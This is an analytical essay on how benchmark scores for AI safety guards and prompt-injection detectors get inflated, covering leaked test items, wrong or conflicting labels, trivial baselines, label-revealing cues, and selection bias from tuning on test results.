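The detector protectai-v2 got a perfect score on the 50 items, but it is unlikely to have trained on them, because a language model wrote them for GuardNet's developers, who never published them as a benchmark. The developers assume some overlap because the language model could have reproduced well-known attacks, but they didn't measure it. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* gives the detector an accuracy of 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets that it hadn't trained on. A detector with that accuracy would get 50 similar items right about 9% of the time by chance, and more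 often if the items were easy.

The detector would be expected to score zero on the JailbreakBench items whether or not it had memorized them. Protect AI built it to find prompt injections, and these items are plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, with no injected instructions. Fomin found that the detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, so Protect AI's warning in the model card that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks" is too strong. But he also found that it flagged none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

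The zero itself is also odd. *GuardNet* presents it as the best F1 over all thresholds, but a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667 on a test that is half harmful. The figure must come from a single threshold or a very limited search. (GuardNet's own ensemble reached 0.714 on the same test, not far above flagging everything.)

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a comparison that also can't separate the effect of training exposure from that of attack type. With one fixed threshold, protectai-v2 missed 14% of jailbreaks, 55% of direct injections and 69% of injections that hijack a model's task from inside a document. Biswas found no near-duplicates between the test datasets, but Protect AI lists the dataset that supplied the jailbreaks among its training sources. The low miss rate on jailbreaks may therefore be partly due to exposure.

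### Unfamiliar datasets with no copied attacks

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, February 2026) comes closer to isolating one cause, though not leaked items. Fomin's classifiers scored 8.0 to 16.5 points lower in area under the ROC curve (AUC) on datasets left out of training than on held-out items from datasets used in training.

Copied attacks can't explain the drop. Fomin searched for duplicates across the 18 datasets and found exact copies of benign prompts (10.5%) but no copies of malicious ones. Copies would also make the drop smaller, because a prompt that appears in two datasets stays in the training data when he leaves one of them out, making the unfamiliar dataset easier. The two tests differ in whether the classifier has trained on other prompts from the same source, with the same format, authors and kinds of attack.

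The search covered copies between datasets but not within them. Near-copies within a dataset could still land on opposite sides of an ordinary random split, so some of the drop may come from them.

Fomin also looked at what the classifiers had learned. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into many features that are easier to interpret, and took the 50 features with the most weight in the classifier. He then retrained the classifier with each dataset left out and calculated

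retention = weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets

keeping the lowest value for each feature. If a feature lost more than half its weight in the worst case, he called it a shortcut. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with one of 0.7.

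Some of these features may not be shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that correctly recognises such attacks would lose its weight once Mosscap was removed from the training data, because hardly any examples would remain. But every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, so the features may only be recognising that text.

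Either way, the paper measures how much a guard gains from training on data from the same source as the test. If a guard scores 10 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset, that drop is not evidence that test items leaked.

### An experiment that controls the leak

All these comparisons have the weakness that the exposed and unexposed items can also differ in difficulty, style or subject. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing which items a model sees and comparing results on the same items with and without exposure.

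*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this in September 2026 with 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQL, a database language, and half in Python. Each task leaves one value blank and offers four candidates. For example, a task might ask for all records with a value of at least some missing number, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the candidates. A private list determines which candidate is correct, and the task contains no clue to the answer, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and has a 25% chance of being right.

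For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. Adapter A was trained on the answers to half the tasks and adapter B on the answers to the other half, so only one adapter was exposed to each task's answer. Both were also trained on the same kind of background data. The effect of exposure is the average difference in accuracy between the exposed and unexposed adapters, in percentage points. The last two columns below show the same comparison after Singh paraphrased the tasks or renamed their tables and fields.

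| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect | Effect, paraphrased | Effect, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

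All twelve intervals exclude zero. Paraphrasing barely reduced the effect, but renaming cut the average from 6.33 to 4.05 points. This agrees with the leak experiments by Opoku and Banahene, in which about three quarters of the gain carried over to rewrites.

Task difficulty can't explain the difference because each task serves as its own control, and adapter training can't explain it because both sides use adapters. The result can therefore be read as causal, unlike those of the guard studies. However, Singh trained each adapter only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

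The sizes of these effects are harder to generalize to released guards than their direction. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, in two formats, which should exaggerate the effect compared with an ordinary leak. But Singh also scaled the adapters' influence on the model by factors of 0.28 to 0.44, which should weaken it. A released guard has no equivalent of either setting.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a less controlled experiment on more ordinary tasks. It compares a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples with another fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics benchmark and zero on another, although both had leaked completely. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million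 clean examples, had an even higher average score, so a high score alone wouldn't have identified the contaminated model.

### Would a guard gain as much?

Guards start from a higher baseline than the models in LeakScale, which got about 75% of the tasks wrong without exposure. Exposure corrected 4% to 14% of the errors, and 19% in the benchmark-repetition experiment. If a guard would mislabel 15% of a benchmark's items without exposure, correcting errors at these rates would raise its score by 0.6 to 2.8 points, even if the entire benchmark had leaked.

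That could be far too low, because guard developers usually fine-tune directly on labelled examples, often for several passes, which teaches a guard the labels very efficiently. The final training runs in the Baszta project by Górski and colleagues lasted ten passes. The guard made hardly any errors on the leaked PL-Guard benchmark, but its score without the leak is unknown.

LeakScale also differs from a guard benchmark in that its answers are arbitrary, so learning the answer to one task can't help with the next. A guard benchmark's labels follow a policy, so a guard that trains on half of the benchmark will probably learn something useful about the other half.

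A LeakScale-style experiment on guards would need to allow for this. A developer could split a benchmark into two halves, keeping related prompts together, and train three guards on the same general data:

- Guard A also trains on the first half.
- Guard B also trains on the second half.
- Guard C trains on neither, but gets the same number of extra examples from another source.

Comparing A with B on each item measures the direct gain from having seen that item. It doesn't measure what both guards learned from the benchmark in general, because that benefit cancels out. Comparing each guard with C on the half it hasn't seen measures this general benefit, although some of it is the ordinary advantage of training on data from the same source, which an official training split would also have given.

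The experiment is practical for small guards. If two guards disagreed on 10% of the items in a benchmark the size of WildGuardTest (1,725 items), the confidence interval for the direct gain would be about ±1.5 points. Each guard would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can easily differ by that much. Nobody appears to have published this experiment on guards.

### Why removing the copies can change nothing

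Developers more often remove the overlapping items from the test, rescore the guard and report how far the score moved, which takes much less work. In a typical case, *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, found that scores on most benchmarks moved by no more than 2.5 points after cleaning. It interprets this as a sign that contamination had "limited impact" on its results.

The trouble is that this test compares leaked items with the remaining items. It doesn't compare the guard with a version of itself that never saw the leak. Here are two made-up guards, each with 20% of a benchmark in its training data:

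| | Leaked items are harder | Benefit spreads to other items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on leaked items, without and with the leak | 75% → 85% | 80% → 85% |
| Accuracy on other items, without and with the leak | 85% → 85% | 80% → 85% |
| Published score | 85% | 85% |
| Score after removing the leaked items | 85% | 85% |
| Score if nothing had leaked | 83% | 80% |
| Inflation | 2 points | 5 points |

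Removal leaves both scores unchanged, even though both were too high.

The medical-imaging study *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026) shows how misleading a stable score can be. It examined a widely used public collection of brain scans, where 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training data. The team trained nine types of image classifier and scored them with and without those 460 images. Removing the images raised balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) by an average of 0.009. The best classifier scored 0.950 both times.

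Vangala and colleagues offer several explanations for this. The duplicated images may have been harder than the rest, the training may have been too short and varied for the classifiers to memorise individual images, or the task may have been so easy that memorising added nothing.

They tried to test the first explanation with two models that hadn't trained on these collections, one specialised in biomedical images and one general-purpose. The biomedical model scored 3.5 points higher on the duplicated images than on the others, while the general-purpose model scored 10.1 points lower. The team reported the contradiction and abandoned the method. If an evaluator uses an independent guard to judge whether leaked prompts are unusually hard, the answer could likewise depend on which guard they choose, so using several is worthwhile.

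Vangala and colleagues still conclude that memorization doesn't drive the scores. They point out that accuracy was unchanged and that the classifiers relied on similar parts of the duplicated and other images. But they never trained a classifier without the duplicates, so the accuracy evidence has the weakness shown in the table.

Their warning about the benchmark itself is well supported. The tumour scans and the healthy scans came from different sources, and a simple model given only file details such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings distinguished them with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best image classifier reached 0.989. Removing duplicates did not fix this problem, and it did not stop the same patients from appearing in both training and test data. Of the 201 test images that the team could trace, 95.5% came from patients who also had scans in the training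 data.

Guard benchmarks can have the same fault when their harmful and safe prompts come from different collections. A simple check is to train a small classifier on only the length, punctuation and formatting of the prompts. If it scores close to the guards, their high scores may reflect the source of a prompt rather than its harmfulness, and a leak can raise them only a little. Górski and colleagues calculate that an even simpler baseline, answering "crime" every time, gets an F1 of 0.910 on Gadzi Język when all categories are pooled, because 97% of the prompts carry that label.

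When Oblakov and colleagues rescored HiveTraceGuard-Pro, its F1 changed by at most 0.017 on most benchmarks. These small changes are compatible with either no inflation or inflation of several points. For Baszta, removing the leaked items from PL-Guard would have left only one item to test on.

Removing the overlap from the training data and retraining is a better test, because the benchmark stays the same and retraining also removes any benefit the overlap gave on other items. Zheng and colleagues did this for the overlapping tool descriptions in StepGuard's training data.

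### A plausible size

No published result directly measures how much leaked items inflate a guard's score, so any estimate has to combine overlap measured in guards with gains measured in other models. Deliberate leaks raised accuracy on the leaked items by 3 to 11 points in LeakScale, by an average of 11 in the benchmark-repetition experiment, and by an average of 25 in the small models that Opoku and Banahene trained. With an overlap of 21.3%, as on HiveTraceGuard-Pro's Aegis 2.0 prompts, those gains would add about 0.7 to 5.4 points to the overall score, though a guard that would have got 80% of the leaked items right anyway can gain at most 4.3 points. With ToxicChat's overlap of 3.2%, they would add less than one point.

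When about a fifth of a benchmark has leaked, a reasonable working estimate is therefore that scores are inflated by one to four points. The inflation could be higher if much of the benefit spreads to other items, and the estimate is based on models that solve mathematics, science and programming tasks. A few points would be enough to change the order at the top of many tables of guard scores, but the evidence doesn't support attributing a 57-point gap to leaked items.

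If nearly the whole benchmark leaked, the guard's score could rise by as much as its error rate without the leak, which could be tens of points on a hard benchmark. It is sensible to discard the score, as Górski and colleagues did with PL-Guard, because no correction would be reliable.

Training on data from the same source as the benchmark probably raises most guards' scores more than copied items do. It added about 11 points to LR-GUARD's F1 and 8 to 16.5 points to the AUC of Fomin's classifiers.

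## What should be checked in the items and labels before scoring?

After leaked items are removed from a benchmark, some of the remaining items may still repeat one another, have wrong labels, or contain wording that reveals the label. These faults distort scores even for a guard model that wasn't trained on the benchmark. An evaluator can find most of them before scoring.

| Fault | False claim it can support | Check |
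|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | The score is very precise | Count the distinct texts |
| Identical items with opposite labels | The guard made avoidable errors | Compare the labels within each group of copies |
| Wrong labels | A guard that shares the labellers' mistakes is the best one | Relabel a random sample |
| Only one class | The guard can tell harmful text from safe text | Score a guard that always gives the same answer |
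| Cues that reveal the label | The guard understands the text or the rule | Score a simple word-counting model |
| Labels made under another policy | The guard fails to enforce its own policy | Compare the labelling instructions with that policy |

### Duplicates and conflicting labels

A benchmark can have far more rows than items. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used a release of BeaverTails to test models trained on different people's safety judgements. The release has 33,396 rows but only 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs. Every pair appears more than once, and 3,075 pairs (28%) are labelled safe in some rows and unsafe in others.

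The rows are probably individual judgements rather than separate items. Ji and colleagues report that an average of 3.34 crowdworkers annotated each pair in the full dataset, with 81.68% agreement on the safety label. The release has about three rows per pair, which is consistent with that average, but it doesn't include the number of people who judged each pair.

Counting every row as an independent item makes the confidence interval too narrow. For a guard with 85% accuracy, the interval is ±0.4 points with 33,396 independent items and ±0.7 points with 11,088. The wider interval is still too narrow because many pairs share a question.

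The conflicting labels also limit the score. A guard that gives identical texts the same verdict must disagree with at least one row in each of the 3,075 groups, so its accuracy over all the rows can't exceed 90.8%. A reader who didn't know this might blame the guard for errors caused by the labels.

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of handling conflicting labels on a sample of 4,096 pairs, without changing the models' answers. In one comparison, a model led by 2.93 points of accuracy when they used each pair's first label, by 2.78 when they averaged over all its labels, and by 3.83 when they dropped the 1,136 pairs with conflicts. The same model led each time, but a one-point change could reorder guards with closer scores.

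It is sensible to keep one copy of each pair, use the majority label where there is one, and report the conflicting pairs separately, since some of them may have no right answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines texts from BeaverTails and WildGuard on which language models acting as annotators disagreed. Some disagreements were slips, such as judging an unsafe prompt instead of its safe response. Others came from a vague policy or different values, for instance about sexual information. A reviewer can correct slips, and a clearer policy can settle some of the other disagreements, but relabelling can't settle those about values.

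Evaluators should state the number of items in each class, because a benchmark's name may not identify the test set. The BeaverTails test set in *SAFETY-J* (2024), for example, has 3,021 pairs, of which 1,733 are unsafe.

### What wrong labels do to a perfect guard

Suppose a benchmark has 500 harmful and 500 safe items, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. A guard that classifies every item correctly is marked wrong on the 50 mislabeled items, so its measured accuracy is 95%.

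A weaker guard that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the label is correct, scores 86%. It matches 855 of the 950 correct labels and, by being wrong, 5 of the 50 incorrect ones. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 9. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that read images and text, shows more generally that randomly swapping a share ε of the labels multiplies the expected contrast by 1 − 2ε. Here ε is 0.05, so the gap is multiplied by 0.9.

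Random label errors lower measured recall and F1 more when harmful items are rare. If only 60 of the 1,000 items are harmful, a 5% error rate mislabels 3 of them as safe and 47 safe items as harmful. The benchmark then has 104 items labelled harmful, and the perfect guard flags only 57 of them. Its measured accuracy is still 95%, but its measured recall is 0.55 and its F1 is 0.70.

Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse a ranking. If the 50 wrong labels came from a keyword filter, a guard that had learned to make the same errors could match all 1,000 labels. It would score 100%, five points above a perfect guard, although its true accuracy would be only 95%.

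*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors found by reading suspicious items by hand most often came from how the benchmark was built, for example with an outdated automatic judge. Some newer benchmarks had also inherited errors from older ones. Guard benchmarks are exposed to inherited errors too, since so many of them reuse the same few collections.

Software can help find wrong labels, but it tends to miss the ones that follow a pattern. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), human reviewers of a document-image benchmark found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Automated detection estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. A model trained on consistent errors learns to reproduce them, so its confident predictions match the wrong labels and the errors aren't flagged.

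That human review took seven annotators about two years. Checking a random sample takes much less work. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 300 items are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A full review can be practical for smaller benchmarks. Before *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of recorded agent actions, was released, five reviewers from its author team checked every record. They changed few of the safe and unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to the finer categories of 129 unsafe records. The earlier automatic filtering had missed those errors.

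Correcting labels may help some models more than others. In *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke in images, a manual audit of 2,800 questions found errors in 12.9%. Models scored between 1.30 and 5.36 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark. The developers rightly don't attribute the whole gain to the corrections, because the two sets contain different questions. Scoring the 2,800 questions with both the old and new labels would isolate their effect.

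### Benchmarks that a trivial guard can pass

Gadzi Język, the Polish benchmark in the Baszta report, contains no safe text. Of its 520 prompts, 505 are labelled "crime", and some of these have other labels too. Górski and colleagues used 333 of the prompts for their main comparison, including 322 labelled "crime". Those 333 prompts have 375 harm labels in total.

A guard that always answers "crime" gets a micro F1, the score pooled across all categories, of 0.910. It gets 322 labels right, raises 11 false alarms and misses 53 labels, so the score is 2 × 322 / (333 + 375). The Baszta guard scored 0.929, and the Sójka guard scored 0.903, slightly worse than always answering "crime".

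Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, separates the trivial guard from the real ones. The trivial guard scores 0.983 on crime and zero on the other four categories, so its macro F1 is 0.197, while the real guards scored 0.712 and 0.782. But macro F1 is unstable on this benchmark because the full set has only four prompts labelled vulgar. The interval for the difference between the two real guards runs from −0.263 to +0.046.

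The missing safe text also distorted the developers' threshold tuning. When they chose thresholds to maximise F1 on Gadzi Język, the guard flagged every safe text they tried as "crime". Tuning on a set that included safe text cut this false-positive rate to 5.5%, but macro F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

A benchmark whose items are all harmful can measure only recall, so a guard that flags everything would get a perfect score. An evaluator can catch problems like this by scoring two imaginary guards, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. If either scores close to what real guards are expected to score, the benchmark needs another metric or more items from the class it lacks.

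### Cues that give away the label

Some benchmarks contain both classes but still can't separate good detectors from bad ones. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues audited benchmarks that test whether a text complies with a written rule (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, August 2026). They trained a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but not their order, and never gave it the rule.

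| Benchmark | Word model's AUC, without the rule | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | Too easy to solve without the rule |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | Too easy to solve without the rule |
| SafePyramid | Above 0.90 | Too easy to solve without the rule |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | Too easy to solve without the rule |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | Usable |
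| IFEval | 0.574 | Usable |

A high score on the first four benchmarks is not evidence that a detector applies the rule. In the audit's example, a guard correctly flags a company for keeping personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion within 90, but it still flags the same case after the rule is removed.

Deleting the most obvious cue may not help. OmniCompliance cases include a field that describes the outcome, such as a fine of 725,000 euros. When Sadhu and colleagues removed that field, the average AUC of their own detector fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text also revealed the label. They found a better solution in a new benchmark that pairs two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. Every fast detector they tested failed it, while models that reasoned step by step did better.

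This matters most for guards that take a policy as input. In the audit, Llama Guard 3 never receives the rule, so its failure to follow one shows only that it was built for a different task. The shortcuts in ordinary guard benchmarks also look weaker. A word model trained on other sources had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.78 on seven safety datasets, including ToxicChat, WildGuard and BeaverTails. An evaluator should train the word model on the benchmark's own training data, which would probably raise its AUC.

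The opposite fault is a label that the guard can't infer from its input. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 44 benchmarks of AI misbehaviour and found four whose labels depended on annotations missing from the detector's input. To check, an evaluator can ask people to label a few items using exactly the text that the guard will receive.

### CourtGuard's label audit

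A label can be correct under the policy that produced it and wrong under the policy a guard enforces. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with *CourtGuard*, a system in which language models argue over whether a response breaks a written policy. They used policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons to review items where CourtGuard disagreed with the benchmark. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

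The paper reports changing 14.67% of the labels in a small sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% (39 of 270) in a small sample from ToxicChat. It gives the size of the BeaverTails sample as 180 in the main text and 150 in the appendix. Only 150 fits the reported percentage, since 22 of 150 is 14.67% and no whole number of items out of 180 gives that figure. The samples from all eight benchmarks also add up to the pooled total of 1,785 items only if the BeaverTails sample has 150.

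Suleymanov and colleagues say that the label changes often reflect different policy assumptions and don't imply that the original labels were wrong, so neither figure is an error rate. For example, one policy prompt in their tests treats medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation, while another dataset's annotators might have accepted the same advice. To test a guard under a new policy, an evaluator should relabel every item, or a random sample, under that policy. Relabelling only the disputed items produces a benchmark that mixes two policies.

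The audit also changed the ranking. The table compares a version of CourtGuard with its closest rival, a system in which several models vote.

| | Correct before the audit | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds of debate) | 1,527 (85.5%) | 1,619 (90.7%) |
| Multi-agent voting (Llama-70B) | 1,529 (85.7%) | 1,593 (89.2%) |

CourtGuard went from two items behind to 26 ahead. Many of the corrections may be right, since unanimous agreement among three people is a demanding standard. But the auditors could see CourtGuard's argument and, like the HaloGuard team, reviewed only disagreements, so any mistakes CourtGuard shared with the benchmark still counted as correct.

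CourtGuard's lead over its rival would disappear if only 13 of the roughly 1,500 unreviewed items had wrong labels that CourtGuard matched and its rival didn't. Correcting each label would take a point from CourtGuard and give one to the rival.

### Reviewing labels without favouring a guard

The simplest protection is to review a random sample of items before running any guard, because the sample will include items that a guard later gets right as well as ones it gets wrong.

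Disagreements are still a useful place to look for mistakes. Guo and colleagues found labelling defects in three benchmarks by examining cases where their detector confidently disagreed with the label. An evaluator who searches this way should use a model outside the comparison, mix in a random sample of agreements, and hide the model's verdicts from the reviewers.

Suppose a guard agrees with 850 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers find that 60 of the 150 disagreements come from wrong labels. Correcting only those raises the guard's accuracy from 85% to 91%. If the reviewers also check 170 of the 850 agreements and find four wrong labels, that suggests about 20 wrong labels among all the agreements, so the guard's accuracy is closer to 89%. With only four errors in the sample, the plausible range is roughly 86% to 90.5%.

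The evaluator should also write the exclusion rules before the review begins and include them in the lock. A rule might remove an item if two of three reviewers can't label it under the chosen policy. Without a rule, the evaluator can easily find something wrong with items that a favoured guard missed. Dropping 20 of those misses would raise an accuracy of 85% on 1,000 items to 86.7%.

The software used to inspect a benchmark needs testing too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own program, which tests whether small changes to safety benchmarks affect models' answers. For two benchmarks, the formatting changes never reached the part of the program that scored the models. A repair then introduced another bug, which made some measured effects exactly zero. Readers couldn't have detected either fault from the reported numbers. Planting duplicates and wrong labels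 in the review set shows whether the software and the reviewers can find them.

### Faults found after scoring

Sometimes a fault is found only after scoring. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in a benchmark that compared five models under two prompts on 30 chest X-ray studies. The audit found that Claude had received the same third prompt in both prompt conditions. The models had also received four images with black and white reversed, and another image was a side view in a set meant to contain only frontal ones.

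Kozłowski calculated that removing the faulty images, the two Claude conditions and the incomplete data would leave 330 pairs of a study and a medical finding, from 24 studies. He didn't publish a new ranking based on them. He had chosen the exclusions after seeing the defects, so a new ranking would have been a new, unplanned experiment, and nobody had validated the automatic labels.

Kozłowski corrected errors that left the necessary data intact. The original analysis had dropped missing results separately for each condition and then matched the rest by position, so it sometimes compared different findings. Matching the results correctly changed the main test statistic from 154.73 to 182.29. He published the corrected figure as a description of the old data but withdrew the claims about which models and prompts were better.

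The same distinction applies to guard benchmarks. An evaluator who discovers duplicate rows after scoring can easily recalculate the score with one copy of each item. But if the labels apply to responses and the guard saw only prompts, recalculating can't help because the guard was never tested on the responses, and the evaluator has to drop the claim the score was meant to support.

Many faults, such as a batch of doubtful labels, fall between these cases. For these, the evaluator should publish the original and corrected scores together, apply the same corrections to every guard, and state that the corrections came after the results. The cleaned benchmark is still useful for development, but a fresh test of the guard needs items whose results nobody has seen.

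## Why does choosing after seeing test results inflate a score?

If a developer tests several versions of a guard and reports the best score, that score will be too high, because part of the best version's lead is luck that won't recur on new prompts. This happens even if the developer has removed every leaked item and corrected every label.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves twenty checkpoints, which are copies of a guard from different points in training. Each has a true recall of 0.80, and the developer tests them all on 500 harmful prompts. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured recall and the true one, is

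√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.0179

If the twenty results are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the developer can expect to report

0.80 + 1.87 × 0.0179 ≈ 0.833

Each checkpoint's score is an unbiased estimate, but reporting only the highest one introduces bias. The usual 95% interval around 0.833 doesn't reveal this bias, since it runs from just above 0.80 to 0.866 and narrowly misses the true value.

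Picking the best of twenty inflates the score less for real checkpoints than for independent ones, because real checkpoints share most of their training and tend to get the same prompts wrong. If the 500 prompts happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together, and picking the best exploits only the luck that differs between checkpoints. When any two checkpoints' scores have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the expected excess in the best of twenty recalls, in percentage points.

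| Harmful prompts | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The correlation can be lower than it looks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five fine-tuned versions of one small language model. It was about 0.90 with all items pooled, but only 0.46 for the equally weighted average of the two benchmarks. The average's correlation was lower because the smaller benchmark, with 8.6% of the items, contributed about 91% of the average's sampling variance, and the models agreed less on that benchmark. Guard papers that weight benchmarks equally have the same problem with their smallest benchmarks, except where every guard scores close to 100%.

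Checkpoints also differ in true quality, so picking the one with the highest test score usually gives the developer a better guard. But luck usually raises that score too, so it is no longer a fair estimate of the guard's quality.

A leaderboard creates this bias even if every developer tests only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bias for 14 language-model benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models. The top scores were an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

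### Choices that use test results

Guard developers and evaluators make many other choices that can depend on test results:

- Checkpoint: the developers of RoBERTa, a widely used text model, kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the same data they reported, according to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.
- Threshold: many guards output a probability, and someone has to choose the value above which a text counts as unsafe. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the report on Google's image guard, applies "optimal thresholds" to that guard and to one of its three competitors. The effect on the guard's own F1 was only 0.8%.
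- Prompt format: this includes the wording of the guard's instructions and the reading of its answers. The treatment of Qwen Guard's "controversial" label moved its recall between 47% and 84%.
- Training mixture: the HaloGuard team adjusted its mixture using results on PolyGuardPrompts.
- Benchmarks to report: suppose two guards are equally good, and a developer tests them on 14 benchmarks but publishes only the seven most favourable results. The developer's guard will lead on more than six of the seven, on average.
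- Competitors to include: this doesn't change a guard's own score, but it can decide who comes first. Górski and colleagues found Baszta ahead of one rival on two of four Polish benchmarks. When they added two more guards, it led on only one.

Readers rarely learn how many versions a developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several private variants on the chatbot ranking site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. In its simulations, a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one this way. Yang and Chen report that Meta tested 27 variants before one release. They calculate that readers should be as cautious about the best of 27 related variants as about the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the related variants are.

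### Baszta and Bielik Guard

The Baszta report shows how much unequal threshold tuning can matter. Górski and colleagues compared their guard, Baszta, with the small version of Bielik Guard, also called Sójka, on the 520 prompts of Gadzi Język. They first tuned Baszta's thresholds on 172 prompts and tested it on the other 348, while Bielik Guard kept its default threshold of 0.5. Then they tuned both guards on the same 187 prompts and tested both on the other 333.

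| | Baszta | Bielik Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, only Baszta tuned | 0.699 | 0.619 |
| Macro F1, both tuned | 0.712 | 0.782 |
| Micro F1, only Baszta tuned | 0.927 | 0.582 |
| Micro F1, both tuned | 0.929 | 0.903 |

Baszta's apparent lead in macro F1 disappeared, and its lead in micro F1 fell from 34.5 points to 2.6. The 2.6-point lead is statistically significant (p = 0.011, one-sided), but the team tested five configurations against Bielik Guard without correcting for multiple tests. Multiplying the p-value by five gives 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The lead is also on a metric where always answering "crime" scores 0.910.

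Most of the original gap came from adapting only one of the guards to the benchmark. Fitting thresholds on the test prompts seems to have mattered much less. When the team fitted Baszta's thresholds on all 520 prompts and scored it on those same prompts, its macro F1 was 0.707, barely higher than the 0.699 it reached on separate prompts. Bielik Guard's default threshold suited this benchmark badly, although *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.770 on the guard's own test set.

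Tuning both guards doesn't remove every advantage. Górski and colleagues disclose that they selected their best model on the Gadzi Język benchmark. They also used it to choose the underlying language model, and wrote synthetic training prompts in the benchmark's imperative style. An overlap search would have missed all of this, because none of the benchmark's prompts appeared word for word in the training data.

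Some of these choices made differences too large to be luck. The chosen language model scored 0.601 in early tests, against 0.282 for the next best. But smaller gains could easily be specific to the benchmark. Averaging the outputs of two Baszta versions raised micro F1 on Gadzi Język to 0.933 (p = 0.004), the strongest result against Bielik Guard in the report. The combination matched the single model on three other Polish benchmarks and did worse on a fourth.

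### When each choice depends on the last result

The best-of-twenty calculation assumes that all twenty checkpoints existed before the test. Developers more often run a test, change something and test again, which can inflate the score more. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that for k models fixed in advance and n test items, the largest error grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier results, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n). Going from 20 models to 2,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.6 and the second by 10.

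Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this inflation on random data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by coin toss, and split them into a training half and a holdout half. They looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Each variable had been chosen partly for a small chance correlation in the holdout, and combining the variables added these correlations together.

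Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout data:

1. The developer submits a model and can use the training data freely.
2. The program compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, allowing for some random noise, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
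4. If they differ by more than the threshold, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

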